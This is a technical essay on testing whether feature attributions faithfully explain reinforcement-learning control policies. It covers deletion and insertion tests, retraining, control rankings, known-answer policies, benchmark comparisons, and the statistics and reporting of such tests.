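| Skill | Features kept | Number of inputs | Overall performance | Forward speed with the five lower-ranked groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance recovery | Joint positions, gravity direction | 15 | 94.7% | Not applicable |
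| Trotting | The same, plus linear velocity and a gait clock | 20 | 99.1% | 11.7% |
| Bounding | The same as trotting, plus angular velocity | 23 | 93.7% | 5.9% |

The new policies also achieved 96 to 101 percent of the full policies' performance when a 10-kilogram box hit the robot and when the robot crossed rubble.

Forward speed is the most informative of these measures. Overall performance in the two gaits averages five scores, and a robot that stands still does well on three of them: torque, body height and body orientation. Heading accuracy is also a weak test, because the formula gives about 50 percent to a robot that moves in no consistent direction. The policies trained on the lower-ranked groups reached 57.3 percent of full heading accuracy.

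The comparison is flawed because the policies differed in their starting poses as well as their inputs. During training, the full policies started each episode in a random pose, while the policies with only the key features started from a few hand-picked poses typical of the skill, which Yu and colleagues designed to make learning more efficient. These better starting poses may have made up for some of the missing information. A fair comparison would use random poses for both full and reduced inputs. Supplementary learning curves include this comparison, but the headline percentages are not based on it.

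Balance recovery also complicates the claim that the key features are necessary. Removing joint positions and the direction of gravity made the skill harder to learn, so far fewer training runs succeeded, but a policy trained without these features recovered about as well as the full policy. The lower-ranked groups contain much of the same information. For example, the positions of the feet relative to the body largely determine the joint angles.

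The 80 percent figure also needs to be interpreted with care. Because scores are averaged within groups, a group of three inputs with a mean score of 2 outranks a group of 12 with a mean score of 1, although the larger group has twice the total. The zero baseline may also have favoured some of the top-ranked groups, because integrated gradients multiply by each input's distance from the baseline. A gravity direction of fixed length can never be zero, and neither can the robot's knee angles, which range from 52.5 to 154.5 degrees, whereas joint velocities are often close to zero.

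When Yu and colleagues included the gait clock, it had a larger share than any sensor group, at 28 percent for trotting and 38 percent for bounding. They left it out of the ranking because it is not a sensor, but every trotting and bounding policy received it. The results therefore show which sensors a robot needs when it already has a gait clock.

Retraining gives evidence about the ranking that does not depend on the baseline, and it is the right test for choosing sensors. However, Yu and colleagues compared the key features only with the full set and with the remaining groups. There are 126 ways to choose four groups out of nine, and retraining on a random sample of them would show roughly how many work as well as the key features.

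### Removing one input at a time

In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) removed inputs from standard simulated tasks to test a way of improving the reward signal when information is missing. Their ordinary agents, trained without that improvement, also serve as a retraining test. They trained some agents with recurrent networks, whose memory carries information from one step to the next.

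The table gives the best average return during training, with the standard deviation across training runs. Hopper has one leg, Walker2D has two and Ant has four.

| Task and removed input | All inputs | Input removed | Input removed, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, body angle | 12,400 | 2,013 ± 32 | 7,957 ± 645 |
| Half Cheetah, forward velocity | 12,400 | 896 ± 494 | 7,939 ± 851 |
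| Hopper, thigh angle | 3,500 | 1,450 ± 1,123 | 2,432 ± 1,067 |
| Hopper, forward velocity | 3,500 | 3,321 ± 136 | 2,878 ± 573 |
| Hopper, all four angular velocities | 3,500 | 372 ± 19 | 3,468 ± 124 |
| Hopper, all four angles | 3,500 | 304 ± 30 | 460 ± 95 |
| Walker2D, forward velocity | 4,050 | 3,640 ± 208 | 1,105 ± 51 |
| Ant, forward velocity | 4,000 | 3,084 ± 607 | 994 ± 4 |

The importance of a measurement can vary greatly between tasks, even when they reward the same behavior. All these tasks reward forward movement, but without forward velocity Hopper lost only 5 percent of its return, while Half Cheetah lost 93 percent. An engineer relying on the reward formula alone would have overestimated how much Hopper needs this measurement.

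Policies with memory regained more than half of the performance lost in Half Cheetah, and nearly all of the performance lost in Hopper when its angular velocities were removed. An agent can work out an angular velocity from two successive angles. Similarly, the cart could do without v if its policy remembered the previous position. Whether a task needs a feature therefore depends on whether the policy has memory.

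On Walker2D and Ant, the agents with memory earned much lower returns than those without, although they had at least as much information. A network with memory can always learn to ignore it, so training must have failed. The return of a retrained policy is therefore only a lower bound on what the remaining inputs allow. A high return proves that those inputs are enough, but the algorithm may fail to find a good policy even when they are.

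### Variation between training runs

Accuracy varies little between runs when image classifiers are retrained. With 90 percent of the pixels removed from ImageNet images, Hooker and colleagues reported 63.53 ± 0.13 percent over five runs. Returns in reinforcement learning can vary far more. Hopper without its thigh angle earned 1,450 ± 1,123 over five runs, which gives a 95 percent interval for the mean return from about 60 to 2,840. Without its torso angle, it earned 2,073 ± 1,424. The two means differ by 623, with a standard error of about 810, so these runs do not show which angle matters more. Half Cheetah's returns varied much less, so its fall to 2,013 ± 32 is clear.

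An average can also be misleading when only some runs learn the skill. If three of five runs learn to hop and two don't, the mean describes none of them. The report should give the share of runs that learned the skill and how well those runs performed. This distinction is necessary to understand Yu and colleagues' result for balance recovery, where removing features lowered the chance of learning more than the quality of the recovery.

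The result also depends on when the tester measures return. When Juliani and colleagues removed one arm angle from a simulated hand that opens a door, the ordinary agent's best average return was 1,472, but its average return at the end of training was 71. Picking the best moment of each run overstates how well unstable policies perform, so the tester should fix the moment in advance or choose it using separate test episodes.

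Two runs can also reach the same return in different ways. Depending on the random starting weights, one cart may learn to use p and another q. An attribution that is faithful to the first policy can then be wrong about the second. If the claim is about what training on this task usually produces, the tester should compute attributions for policies from several runs, as Yu and colleagues did with four policies for balance recovery and 12 for each of the two gaits.

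### What the task needs and what the policy uses

A policy can use a feature the task does not require or ignore one that would help. If the policy has no memory, the cart provides an example of every combination.

| | The task needs the feature | The task can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy uses it | v in the policy −(2p + 0.5v) | p in the same policy, because q could replace it |
| The policy does not use it | v in the policy −2p, which never settles | The motor temperature |

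The rows of this table concern whether the original policy relies on a feature, which one-step and closed-loop tests examine. The columns concern whether a retrained policy can do well without it. A claim that an attribution is faithful is about the original policy, so an attribution that ranks a feature first may still be right if removing the feature badly degrades that policy but a retrained one does well. Retraining results are useful to an engineer who wants to leave a sensor off the next robot. An engineer who has to keep the current robot running if that sensor fails needs the tests on the original policy, because the robot will not retrain itself after the failure.

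Retraining can indirectly help explain why removing a feature ruins the original policy's return. If retraining without the feature restores the return, lack of information cannot be the reason the original policy failed. Either that policy depended on the feature, or it reacted badly to the replacement value. The tester can find out which by repeating the closed-loop test with other replacements.

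### Training with randomly hidden inputs

A compromise is to train one policy while randomly removing some of its inputs. A tester can then remove features without retraining the policy or giving it inputs unlike those in its training data.

Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Connect Four agent with the colours of randomly chosen pieces hidden. The agent could still see which squares were occupied, so it could always make a legal move. This let them compute Shapley values by actually hiding colours, and compare explanation methods in a tournament. In each game, a player saw the colours of only half the pieces, selected by its explanation method.

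Training with hidden colours made the agent play worse. Against a search program that simulated 1,000 games, the agent trained with full information won 93.6 percent of games. An agent trained with up to half of the colours hidden won 66.0 percent, and one trained with up to all of them hidden won 46.9 percent. Wäldchen and colleagues also warn that hiding inputs does not make an agent interpretable if it is trained on the wrong objective.

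Training with hidden inputs can also worsen a robot's performance. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a real two-armed robot on six tasks. The ordinary policy succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, but in only two when its vision cut out at random. Hiding randomly chosen senses during training produced a policy that failed many tasks even with its vision intact. Shikada and colleagues did better by hiding whichever sense the policy currently relied on most and rewarding it for relying on its senses more evenly. That policy succeeded in 15 of 30 trials with intermittent vision loss. The loss in performance is therefore at least partly avoidable, although 30 trials give only a rough estimate.

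This kind of training also changes the policy that the tester set out to explain. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) randomly drops whole sensors while training a navigation policy and notes that this encourages the network to exploit connections between them. The method of Shikada and colleagues deliberately evens out the policy's reliance on its inputs. If the cart trained with p or q missing half the time, it would have to learn to use both sensors, and an attribution for the new policy would rightly credit both. That attribution would not describe the original policy, which uses only p. Training with hidden inputs therefore makes sense when the engineer will also deploy the resulting policy, because the tests and the explanation then apply to the policy that runs the robot.

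To explain an existing policy, the tester can leave it unchanged and train a second network on partly hidden inputs. Park and colleagues describe Eval-X, which does this for classifiers by hiding each pixel with a probability of 50 percent during training. FastSVERL's first network does the same for agents. Such a network has the same drawback as predicted replacement values, because it would assign importance to the cart's unused sensor, q.

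## Checking the test itself: controls, known answers and conflicting scores

A misleading score can come from the test as well as from the attribution. The code may sort the features the wrong way, the replacement value may make an important feature look unimportant, or the policy may react to how unusual the altered input is. Testers can catch many of these faults with controls, which are rankings or policies for which they know roughly what score to expect. The controls below are ordered from least to most work, and the first three need only the set-up of a deletion test.

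### Random rankings

A random ranking shows what score an attribution would get if it contained no information about the policy. For the cart at p = q = 0.4 and v = 0.6, random orders average 0.5 and the correct order scores 0.81. The spread matters too, because one random order in 12 also scores 0.81. If the attribution ranks the features separately in each state, the tester should draw a new random ranking in each state so that luck averages out. If the attribution gives one ranking for the whole policy, a random ranking that scores well by chance can do so in every state. The tester should then apply many random rankings, each to all the states, and report the share that beat the attribution.

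With few features, the tester can compute scores exactly instead of sampling orders. The altered action depends only on which features are missing, so evaluating every subset once gives the score of every order. That takes 16 evaluations per state for the cart and 256 for a lander with eight readings. The same evaluations give the best possible score, which shows how much an explanation could improve on chance.

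Random controls should disturb the policy as strongly as the real intervention does. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) is a good example, although it intervenes inside the network. It held single internal features of the robot-arm policy OpenVLA at a fixed multiple. Holding one feature labelled as movement along −x raised the share of steps in the opposite direction, +x, from 36 to 100 percent. Random features held at the same multiple gave 22 percent. The effect was therefore specific to that feature, and its label was wrong. The runs covered only six to eight starting states per group of tasks.

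*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) included random rankings in an insertion test. This earlier work used agents that play four Atari games by choosing from a short list of discrete actions. The test starts from a fully altered screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 percent of the input. It measures either the estimated return of the chosen action or its advantage, which is how much that return exceeds the state's general value.

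Huber and colleagues report that the random ranking beat every method in two games when the altered pixels were random noise and the test measured the advantage. It scored 0.40 in Frostbite, where the best method scored 0.38, and 0.89 in Space Invaders, where the best scored 0.87. These gaps are far too small to matter, given standard deviations of about 1.2 and 4.2 across 1,000 states, which suggests that this version of the test could not distinguish the leading methods from chance. Without the random ranking, a reader might have picked a winner from the methods' scores in Space Invaders, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.87. When the altered pixels were black and the test measured the estimated return, the same occlusion maps for Frostbite scored 5.65, compared with 0.51 for a random ranking.

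### Rankings by variance and reversed rankings

A second control ranks the features by their variance in the recorded states, without using the policy. Replacing a feature that varies widely usually changes its value more, so this ranking can beat chance. If an attribution beats the random rankings but not this one, its score may come from how widely the sensor readings vary. The attribution may still be right, since the policy may respond most to the readings that vary most.

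If the training program normalises the inputs, every input has a variance of 1, so the control cannot rank them. The tester can instead rank inputs by how far the replacement moves them in each state. For example, when the cart is close to its mark and moving fast (p = q = 0.05, v = 0.6), this ranking puts v first, which happens to be correct.

The reversed ranking should score clearly worse than chance. The table compares the cart's original policy with the one that reacts to disagreement between its position sensors.

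| Policy | Ranking | Score | Score when reversed | Average of all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −(2p + 0.5v) | p, v, q, c | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| −(2p + 0.5v + 10(p − q)) | p, v, c, q | 3.53 | 2.78 | 1.96 |
| −(2p + 0.5v + 10(p − q)) | p, q, v, c | 1.65 | 1.03 | 1.96 |

For the original policy, the ranking scores above chance and its reverse scores equally far below. For the other policy, one ranking and its reverse both score above chance, while another ranking and its reverse both score below. The other policy's scores depend mainly on how long the two sensors contradict each other, so the tester should change the replacement before comparing any attributions.

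This control needs no extra computation if the tester has already run a full insertion test with the same replacement values. Restoring p, v, q and c in turn produces the same altered states as deleting c, q, v and p, in the opposite order. If both tests record the distance from the original action, the two areas are equal.

### Attributions from a policy with randomised weights

If an attribution hardly changes when the tester replaces the policy's learned weights with random numbers, it cannot reflect what the policy learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check for image classifiers in 2018. Huber and colleagues applied it to their Atari agents by randomising the output layer, then the layer before it, and so on, and comparing each new attribution map with the original. They also compared the maps with the sign flipped, and checked that pairs of random maps had a similarity close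 to zero.

Most of the five methods passed. Noise Sensitivity, which blurs part of the screen and adds up the changes in all the outputs, still gave similar maps after the output layer was randomized. When Huber and colleagues changed its formula to use only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the weights. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, so the problem was in the formula.

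LIME also looked suspicious on one of the three similarity measures, the one that compares edges. LIME divides the screen into patches before it scores them, and the patch borders stay in the same place whatever the weights are, so Huber and colleagues blamed the similarity measure more than LIME.

For a state vector, the natural similarity measure is a rank correlation between the two sets of scores. This correlation varies a lot by chance when there are few features. For unrelated rankings, its standard deviation is 0.58 with four features and 0.25 with 17. The tester should average over several random networks as well as many states, because all the states tested on one network share its weights.

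For another control ranking, the tester computes attributions for the randomised policy and uses them to decide the order in which to delete features from the trained policy's input. This ranking should score about as well as a random one. A much better score suggests that the ranking comes from the size of the inputs or the design of the network. For example, if the cart's motor temperature enters as 40 and its position as 0.4, a method that multiplies weights by input values will rank temperature first under most random weights.

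*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) ran a different comparison, testing trained and random networks that plan delivery routes, each with its own attributions. Perturbing the stop with the highest score flipped the trained policies' decisions more often than the random ones'. The ratio was only about 1.7 for one network design and about 3.5 or more for others, which suggests that part of the effect in the first design came from its architecture. However, a random network also depends on some of its inputs, so an attribution can be faithful to it, and a low flip rate may mean only that the network's output is hard to change.

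Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient. They list guided backpropagation, one of the three methods Kim and Choi compared on robot arms, among those that failed. Passing a check proves much less than failing one. For example, the Shapley version that infers absent features from present ones responds to changes in the cart's weights, yet it still assigns importance to the unused sensor q.

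### Policies with known answers

The most demanding control is a policy built so that the tester knows how it depends on each feature. Planting relevant and irrelevant features in the training data is not enough, because the network may not learn to use them as intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on images with relevant objects at the centre and near the edge. It reached 100 percent accuracy using only the objects near the edge, so an attribution that credited both sets of objects, as the designers intended, would have been wrong about the network.

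Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network identifies chosen colours, counts the pixels of each and reports the most common one. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, but every step is known. Integrated gradients failed their accuracy threshold with a black baseline and passed when the baseline matched the images' background, a very dark grey. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong.

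They then used the network to check the perturbation tests. They ranked attribution methods by agreement with the known answer, then by insertion, deletion and a related perturbation score called Sensitivity-N, and calculated the rank correlation between each score's ranking and the known-answer ranking. They repeated this with a version of the network that behaves unpredictably on colours it wasn't designed to handle.

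| Test | Correlation, network ignores unseen colours | Correlation, network reacts to unseen colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion lost almost all its agreement with the known answer, probably because it starts from an entirely artificial image. Even with the well-behaved network, the correlation was only 0.42. The known answer rests on the choice to treat every relevant pixel as equally important. Also, all the networks were built for images or similar artificial tasks. But the experiment shows how a test can go wrong even when nobody disputes what the model does.

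In reinforcement learning, *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) added distractors that moved together with real state features. It trained a model to predict the next state and used gradients to find the features that the agent's actions affect. About half the features selected this way were distractors. This is a fair test of whether gradients can identify what the agent controls, but it doesn't show that the gradients were unfaithful to the model, which may have learned to link the actions with the distractors.

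A tester can build a known-answer controller in four stages.

1. Write a linear controller, such as a = −(2p + 0.5v), and add inputs with a weight of exactly zero. These should include pure noise, a copy of an important sensor and a variable with large values, such as temperature.
2. Run the complete program, from attribution to final area, and compare the scores with a hand calculation. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline should reach 0.81 for the cart. A lower score points to a mistake in the signs, normalisation or sorting.
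3. Add a limit on the command, and then a term that is zero in every recorded state, such as 10(p − q). This term does the same job as the unseen colours in *AttributionLab*.
4. Append the zero-weight inputs to the first layer of the real trained policy. Its actions stay the same, and the policy provably ignores the new inputs.

The last stage gives only part of the answer, but for the network the tester wants to explain. An attribution meant to show what the policy uses fails if it gives much credit to an appended input, and the deletion test fails if it rates that failed attribution better than one that ranks the appended inputs last. Neither result would count against an attribution meant to show which sensors are informative.

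### XRL-Bench and its four scores

*XRL-Bench* applies four scores to the same policies. It is the benchmark in which the choice between zeros and noise changed the ranking of the methods. Xiong and colleagues used four environments with state vectors: Cart Pole (four features), Lunar Lander (eight), Flappy Bird (12) and the basketball game Dunk City Dynasty (520).

Let a(x) be the action the policy chooses in state x and f(x) the network's output for the explained action. For the K highest-ranked features,

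$$\mathrm{AIM}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbf{1}\bigl[a(x_{\text{top }K\,=\,0}) = a(x)\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{PGI}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x)-f(x_{\text{top }K\,+\,\text{noise}})\bigr| .$$

N is the number of states, and the bracket equals 1 when the action stays the same and 0 otherwise. AIM is the share of states in which the action stays the same after the important features are set to zero, so lower is better. PGI is the average change in output when noise is added to the important features, so higher is better. AUM and PGU apply the same formulas to the K lowest-ranked features, so higher is better for AUM and lower is better for PGU. Each reported score is the area under the curve over all values of K. These are the results for Lunar Lander.

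| Method | AIM (low is good) | AUM (high is good) | PGI (high is good) | PGU (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.258 | 4.895 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 5.988 | 4.321 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.203 | 0.614 | 5.963 | 4.317 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.203 | 0.618 | 5.930 | 4.375 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.179 | 3.755 |
| Perturbation Saliency | 0.382 | 0.353 | 4.847 | 5.528 |
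| SARFA | 0.388 | 0.363 | 4.953 | 5.169 |

TabularSHAP and TabularLIME swap first and fifth place between AIM and PGI. TabularSHAP trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent's recorded choices and then explains the trees, which may be part of the reason. AIM also measures the agent's choices, whereas PGI measures a network output that the trees were not trained on.

Comparing AIM with AUM, or PGI with PGU, is a reversed-ranking control, which checks whether altering a method's top-ranked features has more effect than altering its bottom-ranked ones. Perturbation Saliency and SARFA fail it on Lunar Lander, where altering their bottom features had more effect. On Flappy Bird, six methods (all except TabularSHAP) fail when the features are altered with zeros, but four of the six pass when noise is used instead. The Flappy Bird agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps,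 so a score based on unchanged actions depends heavily on which action the agent takes when it is given zeros.

Xiong and colleagues sorted the features by both signed and absolute score, and reported the better result. This favours methods that produce negative scores, because SARFA and Perturbation Saliency produce only positive ones, so both sorts give them the same ordering. If two orderings differ only by independent random errors of equal size, taking the better one improves the expected result by 0.56 standard deviations. The results also include no random ranking or standard errors, and they come from one trained agent per environment.

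### A counterpart with continuous actions

The *XRL-Bench* agents all choose from fixed lists of actions. A newer benchmark, *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), also uses a game. It scores written explanations by whether a language model can use them to predict the policy's decision in a new state, so it doesn't directly test a ranking of features.

Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) come closer to a continuous-control counterpart in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, although they tested only SHAP. They used a version of Lunar Lander with continuous thrust and five simulated walking or swimming robots. To give each feature one importance score, they divided each command's absolute SHAP values by that command's standard deviation, then averaged over commands and states. They then fixed one feature at its average, ran the agent for 100 episodes and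 recorded the return.

The table gives the correlation between importance and the return that remained. If an explanation faithfully identifies the features that task performance depends on, this correlation should be strongly negative.

| Environment | Features | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous | 8 | −0.83 |
| Walker2D | 17 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 |
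| Half Cheetah | 17 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 |

We can learn little about SHAP from the Hopper result, because hiding any one feature made the return collapse. When every removal does about the same damage, no ranking can predict the differences. New agents trained without a feature mostly earned around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the agent trained with all of them, so the original agent usually collapsed because it had learned to rely on the hidden feature, not because the task required it.

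These correlations are also imprecise. If the features are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.58 for Hopper and from about −0.81 to −0.07 for Half Cheetah. The average return can also hide two different outcomes. Without the angle of its front tip, Swimmer either swam well or stopped moving, depending on which side it assumed the tip was on.

### Why the scores conflict

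Zeroing an input usually changes it much more than jittering it does. For the cart policy a = −(tanh(10p) + 0.5v) at p = 0.4 and v = 0.6, zeroing ranks p first. Jittering with noise of standard deviation 0.01 ranks v first, because it changes the action by about 0.004 through v and by only 0.0001 through p. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness for a stated family of interventions, which implies that the two results do not contradict each other.

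Deletion and insertion can conflict even with the same replacement value. Suppose the cart takes whichever position reading is larger, as protection against a sensor that drops to zero:

$$a = -(2\max(p,q) + 0.5v).$$

At p = q = 0.4 and v = 0.6, removing one position sensor changes nothing, but restoring one recovers the whole position term.

| Ranking | Deletion area (high is good) | Insertion area (low is good) |
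|---|---|---|
| p, q, v, c | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| v, p, q, c | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| p, v, q, c | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The ranking that does best on insertion does worst of the three on deletion. A ranking scores better on deletion when it puts both sensors first, because the position term disappears only when both are gone. It scores better on insertion when it puts the second sensor after the velocity, because one sensor is enough to restore the position term. An engineer can use the deletion result to find which failures would disable the cart, and the insertion result to find a minimal set of sensors.

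Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, found that deletion and insertion ranked attribution methods for image classifiers in nearly opposite orders. They tested six methods on three networks, using 5,000 small photographs. On the standard network, integrated gradients came first in deletion and last in insertion, while GradCAM, which produces smoother maps, did the reverse. The rank correlations between the two tests work out at −0.83, −0.89 and −0.71 for the three networks. GradCAM did worse than a random ranking in deletion on the standard network but was the only method to beat one in insertion.

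Nielsen and colleagues attribute the conflicting scores to the replaced pixels, which the networks had not been trained on. The range of percentages they tested probably also contributed. The deletion test stopped after removing 45 percent of the pixels, so its images were at least 55 percent intact. The insertion test stopped after restoring 45 percent, so its images were at most 45 percent intact, and the two tests had no altered images in common.

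The proposed alternative adds a small multiple of the attribution to the input and measures how much accuracy falls. Plain gradients and a smoothed version of them scored highest on this test. But the gradient is the direction in which a smooth output changes fastest, so a test that moves the input along the attribution favours gradients. The test would also need adapting for a controller, because it would add attribution scores to positions in metres and temperatures in degrees.

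Different explanations can sometimes get nearly the same score. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, three gradient-based methods highlighted different families of features, but the rates at which perturbing their top-ranked stop flipped the decision were within 0.02 of each other. A method can also be right about one property of an effect and wrong about another. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changed 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 with their direction. A controller's attribution could likewise identify the right sensor but give the wrong sign.

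### Methods that optimise the test

If the tester knows which changes a test will make, it may be possible to calculate the attribution that wins it. Infidelity, the squared gap between predicted and actual changes, is a clear example. Let I be the amount subtracted from the features and φ the vector of scores per unit of each feature. Sarpong and Commey give the scores that minimise infidelity:

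$$\phi^* = \mathbb{E}\bigl[II^\top\bigr]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,\bigl(f(x)-f(x-I)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The attribution with the lowest infidelity is an ordinary least-squares fit to the results of the test. For the cart policy with tanh, replacing one feature at a time with zero gives a best attribution of −2.5 for p and −0.5 for v. Adding tiny noise instead gives −0.013 for p and −0.5 for v. Each attribution is the best possible for its own version of infidelity, but the first ranks p as more important and the second ranks v as more important.

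A network trained on a masking objective, such as VisionMask, does something similar, but less exactly. Its high deletion and insertion scores don't show that its masks would predict the effects of other interventions, such as freezing a sensor.

Tuning an existing method can have the same effect. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose ones that scored well on insertion over ten representative states. This gave every method a fair chance, but it also fitted each one to the kind of test used in the final comparison. Still, no method did well on all four versions of the test. When the test replaced pixels with black, occlusion with black patches did very well on the estimated return. Occlusion with grey patches did much better with random noise as the replacement than with black pixels, where it scored about the same as a random ranking. The difference is an effect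 of the shared reference value.

To compare methods fairly, the tester tunes each one with the same effort, then scores it on new episodes and with at least one new replacement for the removed inputs. Closed-loop results are also useful if the explainer was trained on one-step changes. The tester should fix all the settings before getting access to the final test.

### How many independent results there are

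Because states in one episode resemble one another, they count for less than the same number of independent states. With N states divided equally among episodes of m states each, the effective sample size for a claim about one agent is roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between episodes.

Suppose a tester compares two attributions on 100 states from each of ten episodes, and one leads by 0.03 in average deletion area. The difference varies with a standard deviation of 0.20 between states of the same episode and 0.05 between episode averages. Then ρ = 0.0025/0.0425 = 0.059, and the 1,000 states are equivalent to about 147 independent ones. Accounting for this correlation raises the standard error from 0.0065 to 0.017, so the lead is 1.8 standard errors rather than 4.6. Recording more states from the same ten episodes hardly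 helps, because the standard error cannot fall below 0.05/√10 = 0.016.

If the claim is about agents that this training method usually produces, variation between agents matters too. Suppose its standard deviation is also 0.05. With one agent, the standard error for the broader claim is 0.053, and the tester could not estimate the part that comes from variation between agents. Using ten agents, with one episode and 100 states each, would reduce the standard error to 0.023 for the same total number of states.

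*The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) gives an idea of realistic sample sizes, although it studies monitoring rather than attributions. It uses 21 Half Cheetah agents, 11 trained with one algorithm and ten with another, each run for 50 episodes. The 1,050 episodes contain about a million steps but come from only 21 independently trained agents. Returns ranged from roughly 10,000 to 17,000 with the first algorithm and from 6,000 to 8,000 with the second, so results also need to be reported separately for each algorithm.

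The bootstrap is a convenient way to calculate a confidence interval. The tester draws whole episodes, tasks or agents at random with replacement, recomputes the average and repeats this thousands of times. *FACT* (2026), which assigns credit to the actions of agents working on long tasks, resamples by source to calculate its 95 percent intervals. The unit resampled should match the claim: episodes for one agent on one task, tasks for one agent across a family of tasks, and agents for a training method. With only five agents, the bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow. It is safer to average within each agent and use the t distribution, which raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 2.78.

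Testing many methods, environments and scores also produces some good results by chance. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* corrected for this, and six of its 15 tests remained significant. A controller study that tries seven methods with four scores in four environments produces 112 results, so researchers should choose the main comparison before running it.

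### What to report

A disagreement over a score is hard to settle if the report omits a choice that could change the score. A report on a controller test needs to state more than the five choices that Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state for an attribution: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference value, the path from reference to input, the distribution of perturbations, and any rule for passing credit through the network.

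| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | The policy output or outcome that the attribution explains |
| Policy | Training method, number of agents, normalisation of inputs, memory, and whether the test used the mean action |
| Attribution | Method, software version, settings and the five choices above |
| Ranking | Signed or absolute scores, groups of features and the rule for ties |
| Replacement | Its value, whether the tester inserted it before or after normalisation, and how often a random value changed |
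| Measurement | The distance or return, its units, the scaling of each command and the good direction |
| Curve | Full or partial, one-step or closed-loop, and the formula for the area |
| Sample | Numbers of states, episodes, tasks and agents, and how the tester chose them |
| Controls | Scores for random, variance-based and reversed rankings, for randomised weights and for a known-answer policy |
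| Selection | Every ordering, setting and score the tester tried, and the rule for choosing among them |
| Uncertainty | Paired differences, intervals and the unit of resampling |

Publishing the recorded states, rankings and altered actions as well lets others recompute the result with a different distance or unit of resampling. For 1,000 Half Cheetah states, a full one-step deletion curve contains 18 actions per state, each with six commands. That makes 108,000 numbers, which fit in a small file. Testing another replacement value also requires the policy's weights.
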